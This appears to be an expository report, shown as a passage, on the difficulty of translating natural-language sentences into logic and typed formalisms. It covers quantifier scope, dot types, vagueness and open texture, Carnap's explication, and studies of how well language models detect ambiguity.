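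Gui and colleagues found that rewording theorems and proofs changed how often models translated them correctly, though it should have had no effect. They had other models paraphrase correct theorems and proofs, then counted a translation as correct if Lean accepted it and a model judged both the statement and the proof faithful. On miniF2F, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B rose from 1.2% correct to 12.7% with one style of paraphrase, while ProofBridge fell from 21.3% to 17.6% with two of them. ProofBridge scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original wording but lower on all four paraphrases, so a ranking based on one wording may not hold for another.

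## Why natural language resists fixed types

Testing a translation into logic involves comparing the formula with what the sentence means, but many sentences have more than one defensible meaning. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, a collection of sentences and formulas generated by GPT-4. They called a sentence ambiguous if, with the vocabulary fixed, it had two defensible translations that were not equivalent. They found that 17.8% of the FOLIO items and 51% of the MALLS items were ambiguous. These shares depend partly on judgment, because the two reviewers, who had both studied logic, initially disagreed about ambiguity in 10.2% of the FOLIO items and 13% of the MALLS items.

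Ambiguity also distorts measurements of how well models translate. After Brunello and colleagues corrected the reference formulas, Gemma 4 31B matched them on 82.7% of the unambiguous FOLIO items but only 74.2% of all items, which implies about 35% of the ambiguous ones. Some of these mismatches are probably good translations of a different reading from the one in the reference formula. On MALLS, though, two weaker models scored slightly higher when the ambiguous sentences were included.

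### The order of "every" and "a"

"Every student read a book" has two translations:

- ∀y (Student(y) → ∃x (Book(x) ∧ Read(y, x)))
- ∃x (Book(x) ∧ ∀y (Student(y) → Read(y, x)))

The top formula can be true if each student read a different book, while the bottom one is true only if they all read the same book. Linguists call this scope ambiguity, because the readings differ in which quantifier takes scope over the other. A model might accept the sentence in the weaker sense and later drift to the stronger one, for example by planning a class discussion of "the book everyone read".

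A system can sometimes avoid choosing between the two readings. If every student read the same book, then each student read something, so the bottom formula implies the top one. When the sentence is a premise, any conclusion that follows from the top formula therefore follows under both readings. When the sentence is the conclusion, the system has to prove the bottom formula. This doesn't work for "every student saw a teacher with a telescope", an example from Clark and Katz. The students may have looked through the telescope or the teacher may have been holding it, and neither reading implies the other.

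Clark and Katz's parser produces Minimal Recursion Semantics, a notation that leaves quantifier scope open. It records the parts of the sentence's meaning and the constraints on how they can nest, but doesn't fix which quantifier is outermost. Another program lists the permitted nestings when someone needs a formula. The list can become very long because n quantifiers can have up to n! orders, or 24 for four quantifiers. Clark and Katz note that long sentences can also have thousands of parses.

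A person still has to decide which readings are acceptable. *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025) gives the example "A child climbed every tree". English speakers generally prefer the reading that follows the word order, with one child climbing all the trees, but the grammar also allows a different child for each tree. Clark and Katz's system accepted five formulas of this less preferred kind that their benchmark counted as wrong. They argue that these were legitimate readings missing from the benchmark.

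### One noun with two types

In "the book is heavy and well argued", "heavy" can apply only to a physical object and "well argued" only to a text's content. A type system that labels the book as a physical object rejects "well argued", and one that labels it as information rejects "heavy". Splitting the noun into two symbols doesn't help, because the sentence applies both descriptions to a single subject.

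James Pustejovsky, a linguist, proposed in *The Generative Lexicon* (1995) that such nouns have a complex type, which he wrote with a dot, as in Physical • Information. Zhaohui Luo, a computer scientist, later built dot types into a type theory with automatic conversions. The check then runs as follows:

1. "Book" has the type Physical • Information.
2. "Heavy" requires something physical, so the system converts the book to its physical aspect.
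3. "Well argued" requires information, so the system converts the book to its informational aspect.
4. Both results are propositions, so "and" can join them.

A dot type suits a word like "book", whose meanings are aspects of one thing, but not a word like "bank". "The bank is steep and offers good mortgages" sounds like a joke because a riverbank and a financial institution are separate things. Whoever writes the dictionary for the type system has to tell these two kinds of words apart.

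Dot types also leave room for drift in counting. Suppose that a shelf holds three copies of the same novel:

- There are three books on the shelf.
- Ann has understood every book on the shelf.
- So Ann has understood three books.

Every sentence is well typed, but the argument's first premise is about the number of copies and its conclusion is about the number of works. Stergios Chatzikyriakidis and Luo have proposed giving each noun a criterion of identity, which for "book" determines when two things count as the same book. That criterion has to change with the verb, since people buy copies but understand works.

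### Descriptions that assume something exists

A phrase such as "the least n such that" presupposes that there is such a number. Suppose a shop reports that the least number of days within which every parcel arrived is more than 5. Write L(n) for "n is the least number of days within which every parcel arrived". If one parcel never arrived, no number satisfies L. Following Bertrand Russell's analysis in *On Denoting* (1905), we would translate the report as:

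- ∃n (L(n) ∧ n > 5)

This is false if a parcel is missing. But "the least number of days is not more than 5" could then mean either of two things:

- ¬∃n (L(n) ∧ n > 5)
- ∃n (L(n) ∧ n ≤ 5)

The top formula is true, since no number satisfies L. The bottom one means that every parcel arrived within 5 days, which is false. A model that correctly rejects the shop's report could then replace the true denial with the false one, because both have the same English wording.

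In *On Referring* (1950), P. F. Strawson objected to Russell's analysis of definite descriptions, phrases of the form "the so-and-so". He argued that someone who uses such a phrase presupposes that the thing exists rather than asserting it, and that if it doesn't exist, the statement is neither true nor false. For a phrase like "the smallest number with property P", type theory can enforce the presupposition by requiring a proof that such a number exists. Lean's `Nat.find` requires this proof, but `sInf` does not.

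The proof that a phrase refers to something can come from earlier in the same sentence. "If every parcel arrived, the least number of days was more than 5" makes sense even if a parcel is missing. The "if" clause assumes that every parcel arrived, and a finite number of parcels that all arrived must have a last arrival, so "the least number of days" refers to something under that assumption. Dependent types let the second half of the sentence use the proof that the first half assumes.

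### Blurred boundaries and unforeseen cases

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness. An ambiguous word has several separate meanings, while a vague word such as "tall" has one meaning without a sharp boundary. Vagueness creates an old puzzle. Suppose that a person of 200 cm is tall, and that anyone 1 mm shorter than a tall person is also tall. After 800 applications of that rule, a person of 120 cm counts as tall. No single step looks wrong, so nobody can identify the step at which "tall" stopped being used correctly.

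The simplest remedy is a stipulated cutoff, such as 180 cm. Supervaluationism, which the philosopher Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, is less arbitrary. It counts a statement as true only if it is true under every reasonable cutoff. A solver can apply the same idea if the cutoff c remains unknown:

- 175 ≤ c ≤ 190
- ∀x (Tall(x) ↔ height(x) ≥ c)

These formulas imply that someone of 195 cm is tall and someone of 170 cm is not, while the answer for someone of 183 cm is "uncertain". They also connect borderline cases. If the ledger already records that Ann, who is 183 cm, is tall, then adding that Bea, who is 185 cm, is not tall makes it unsatisfiable. A solver can therefore catch some drift in a vague term without anyone fixing its exact boundary. However, someone still had to choose the limits of 175 and 190 cm, which are as sharp as any cutoff.

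In *Verifiability* (1945), Friedrich Waismann described a deeper difficulty, which he called open texture. A term with no borderline cases now may acquire them later. He asked whether we would call a creature a cat if it looked like one but grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. Our rules for using "cat" don't settle the question. Waismann argued that stricter rules can remove vagueness but not open texture, because nobody can foresee every circumstance.

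Even a definition that meets the criterion of eliminability has open texture, because the words that replace the defined term have it too. Suppose a shop defines delivery as the moment a courier hands the parcel to the customer, and a year later starts selling downloads. The refund program still requires a delivery date, so a programmer fills in the time of the download. The formula has not changed, but it now applies to something the rule's writers never considered. A "not covered" value would let the program send such cases to a person, but only if someone notices they are new.

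### Replacing one word with another

As *LGMT* showed with "car" and "vehicle", replacing a word with a broader one can break an inference. In that example the model noticed the difference and changed its answer from "yes" to "unknown". The usual formal device is subtyping, in which Car is a subtype of Vehicle because every car is a vehicle. Whether a replacement is safe then depends on where the word stands:

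| Original | After the replacement | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| I own a car | I own a vehicle | Yes |
| I own a vehicle | I own a car | No |
| No vehicles may enter | No cars may enter | Yes |
| No cars may enter | No vehicles may enter | No |

A list of related words is therefore not enough, because "no" reverses the direction in which one word can safely replace another. Near-synonyms can be even harder. "Cheap" and "inexpensive" overlap, but "cheap" can also mean badly made, and then neither word is simply a subtype of the other.

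Replacing a word throughout an argument with a new symbol doesn't affect the argument's validity, because validity doesn't depend on the names of predicates. *LGMT* used such replacements to test six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. One example turns a premise about social media applications into one about objects with "property P". The models' answers were particularly sensitive to these replacements, which suggests that familiar words had been influencing their reasoning.

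### Typed grammars for part of a language

Richard Montague, a logician, argued around 1970 that English could have a semantics as exact as that of a logical language. In a simplified version of his system, e is the type of individual things and t the type of truth values:

- student : e → t
- slept : e → t
- every : (e → t) → ((e → t) → t)

"Student" takes a thing and returns true if it is a student. "Every" takes "student" and then "slept", and returns true if everything that is a student slept. "Every student slept" therefore has type t, the type of truth values. Each rule of grammar has a matching rule of meaning, so we can calculate what a sentence means from its words and structure.

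Montague's *The Proper Treatment of Quantification in Ordinary English* (1973) gives such rules for a small fragment of English, with a few dozen words including "every", "the", "a", "believe that" and "seek". The rules derive both readings of a sentence with two quantifiers by building the sentence in different orders. They also explain why "John seeks a unicorn" doesn't imply that unicorns exist. The fragment has no plurals, questions or commands, although later linguists extended the method to many of these.

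Montague's types would stop very little of the drift in this report's examples. "Book" and "stone" have the same type, so "the stone is well argued" passes a type check. His rules also leave the meanings of individual nouns and verbs almost entirely unspecified, so they would not separate the two senses of "man".

Aarne Ranta's *Type-Theoretical Grammar* (1994) uses finer types. It builds on the type theory of Per Martin-Löf, in which a common noun such as "man" can itself be a type. This helps with sentences like "if a man owns a donkey, he beats it". Translating it piece by piece into first-order logic gives:

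- ∃x ∃y (Man(x) ∧ Donkey(y) ∧ Owns(x, y)) → Beats(x, y)

The quantifiers' scope ends at the arrow, so the last x and y are unbound. Ranta's translation treats "a man owns a donkey" as a type whose members are triples of a man, a donkey and a proof that the man owns the donkey. The whole sentence is then a function that takes any such triple and returns a proof that the man beats the donkey. "He" and "it" refer to the man and the donkey in the triple.

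Ranta's fragment covers quantifiers, pronouns that refer back to earlier sentences, and some expressions of time. But if "student" is a type, "Ann is a student" is part of the setup rather than a claim that an argument can question or deny. Expressing "Ann is not a student" then requires a separate predicate. Ranta's rules, like Montague's, also require the meanings of nouns and verbs to be supplied separately.

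A phrase can even leave open whether to formalize it as a type, a predicate or a name. Brunello and colleagues found that FOLIO translates "school events" as the name of a single object. They would normally use a predicate that applies to each event, but they didn't count the name as an error when a problem used it consistently. They see no principled basis for preferring a finer or coarser vocabulary without more context.

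### Restricting the writer instead

A controlled natural language makes the opposite bargain. Its designers don't try to interpret the sentences people ordinarily write. They allow only a subset of the language and give each permitted sentence one reading. Attempto Controlled English, which researchers at the University of Zurich have developed since the 1990s, looks like ordinary English but has fixed rules of interpretation:

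| Attempto sentence | Its only reading | How to express the other reading |
|---|---|---|
| Every student reads a book. | The students may read different books. | There is a book that every student reads. |
| A student sees a teacher with a telescope. | The student uses the telescope. | A student sees a teacher who has a telescope. |

A parser translates the text into a form of first-order logic and paraphrases its interpretation so that writers can check it. Writers have to learn the rules, but readers need much less training. This carries some risk, because a reader who doesn't know the rule may assume that the teacher has the telescope.

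A language model that rewrites ordinary prose in Attempto can still mistranslate it, because the model chooses how to interpret the prose. Attempto also leaves the meaning of nouns and verbs to the user. But because both versions are in English, people who can't read formulas can compare them.

### Explication and the charge of changing the subject

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that we should often replace a vague concept instead of describing it. He called this explication, and in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he gave four criteria for judging the replacement:

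- similarity: in most cases, we can use it where we used the old concept
- exactness: explicit rules govern its use
- fruitfulness: it lets us state many general laws
- simplicity: it is as simple as the other three criteria allow

One of Carnap's examples of explication is "fish". The everyday word once covered whales, and zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes them. This let them say much more about all the animals the concept covered. Carnap didn't require an explication to closely resemble the everyday concept, and he thought it could be more or less satisfactory but not true or false.

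Strawson objected, in a 1963 volume of essays on Carnap, that replacing an everyday concept with an exact scientific one changes the subject. If the everyday concept puzzles us, the exact one doesn't resolve the puzzle, because our question was about the everyday one. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart.

Carnap replied in the same volume that natural language is like a pocketknife, useful for many things, but that special tools do particular jobs better. His defenders can add that explication begins by clarifying which use of the old concept matters, so anyone proposing a replacement has to say what question it should answer. Whether the subject has changed then depends on that question. When a customer wants a refund and asks whether her order is late, the policy's definition of "late" is enough to answer her,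 but it isn't enough if she wants to know whether she was right to be annoyed.

As Strawson's objection suggests, explication can still cause drift. A solver may prove that a parcel was not "late" as the refund policy defines the word, and a chatbot may then tell the customer that her parcel wasn't late. The customer takes "late" in its everyday sense, which the proof didn't address. The chatbot can avoid this by saying "not late under the refund policy".

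### Harm from closing an open question

Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that some terms should not have a single meaning. They call it "ambiguity collapse" when a language model settles on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the people who would normally debate its meaning. They exclude words like "bank" when the context shows which meaning is correct. They also accept that a model often has to choose an interpretation to be useful.

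One case Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss is an insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to explore the word's ordinary meaning. The model gave a definite yes, though other prompts produced the opposite answer. A judge would normally compare the possible definitions and publish reasons that others could criticize or appeal. Newsom's critics mostly ask whether a model can find the right answer, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues question whether there is a single right answer.

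In other cases, leaving a term's meaning open lets people cooperate. Diplomats sometimes draft a clause loosely so that states with different interests can sign it. A precise version could reveal a disagreement and end the agreement. A type system that required one meaning for every term would carry the same risk.

A stipulated definition still has advantages over a model's unstated choice of meaning. It has an author, and readers can see it and propose another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons for treating a model's choices differently from an institution's: the model's choices lack these safeguards, models apply their interpretations at a very large scale, and users tend to take their answers as final. But a definition removes only ambiguity. A content policy may define "harmful" clearly and still leave a model to decide whether a borderline post is harmful enough to remove.

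Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often these harms occur. It would also be hard to test by comparing models. They cite a study in which models applying the same written principle about benefiting humanity disagreed in 85% of scenarios, and they take this as a sign that the principle has several reasonable readings. But they say agreement would be no better and might be worse, because it would hide the choice between readings. To test for harm, researchers would have to study what users lose when they see only one reading.

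One remedy is a content-policy system that judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who wrote the policy so they can see where the wording needs work. Like other tests based on repeated answers, this misses cases in which the model makes the same choice every time.

### How well models notice ambiguity

A model can show users several readings of a sentence only if it detects them. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, collected 1,645 examples of ambiguity labeled by linguists. Human raters accepted 32% of GPT-4's clarified sentences, compared with 90% of those in the dataset.

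More recent open models still do poorly when they have to answer immediately. Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked 12 models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families whether Chinese sentences were ambiguous. The table compares the best result with the score a model would get by calling every sentence unambiguous.

| Dataset | Sentences | Best model (%) | Always "unambiguous" (%) |
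|---|---|---|---|
| CHA-Gen | 5,712 | 62.7 | 57.7 |
| CHAmbi | 2,677 | 63.6 | 66.6 |

Only two of the 12 models beat that simple strategy on CHA-Gen, and none did on CHAmbi. When Mo and colleagues showed the models two sentences from CHA-Gen and asked which was more ambiguous, accuracy ranged from 51% to 56%, where chance is 50%. Writing out their reasoning helped the models in most cases, but Qwen3 32B still sometimes missed the second reading, attributed the ambiguity to the wrong part of the sentence or settled on one reading too early. None of these models was among the leading models of 2026.

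Models are much better at finding ambiguity when told what to look for. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet a list of ambiguity types and asked them to find exactly three in each business task. All four were nearly perfect at finding imprecise definitions and inconsistent information, but their results on the other types were more uneven. The test doesn't show that they would have noticed the problems unprompted.

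Even when models recognize an ambiguity, they rarely ask clarifying questions, according to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026). Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, found a related signal inside models. They subtracted a model's average internal state for clarified sentences from its average state for ambiguous ones. Adding this difference back made models only slightly more likely to call a sentence ambiguous, especially if it really was. It could also mislead them. In one example, a model became less confident about a question on "the current Dalai Lama" because several people have held the title.

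Missing an ambiguity often does no damage. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) found that, in general, neither ambiguous nor underspecified words harm models' performance. In most texts the context leaves only one sensible reading, and a model can choose it without considering the others. The poor scores on isolated sentences are therefore weak evidence of how often ambiguity leads to wrong answers in ordinary use.

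### Drift and legitimate revision

People also change the meanings of terms for good reasons, and a system that prevented every change would stop them from learning. In *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), the philosopher Imre Lakatos follows a long debate about Euler's formula for polyhedra, solids with flat faces. With V corners, E edges and F faces, the formula is:

- V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has twice as many of each, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Someone who wants to keep the rule that corners minus edges plus faces equals 2 for every polyhedron can reply that the hollow cube isn't really a polyhedron.

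If "polyhedron" included hollow solids earlier in the argument and the speaker now excludes them without saying so, the term has drifted. The formula seems to have survived a counterexample, but it now covers fewer solids. If the speaker announces the narrower definition, this is a revision, and others can ask whether it has any purpose besides saving the formula and whether earlier results still hold. A theorem that is true of all polyhedra in the narrow sense may be false of hollow solids.

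A revised definition can be bad even when it is announced. A company could openly redefine "delivery" to avoid paying refunds. But customers could see the change, object to it, and insist that orders placed under the old definition keep the old terms.

Proof assistants handle revision well. If someone changes a definition in a Lean file, Lean rechecks the later proofs that depend on it and reports any that fail. In prose, a writer can give the new concept its own name, state how it relates to the old one, and recheck every conclusion that used the old meaning. A ledger could help if it recorded which definition each commitment relied on, because the system could then find the commitments that need rechecking.
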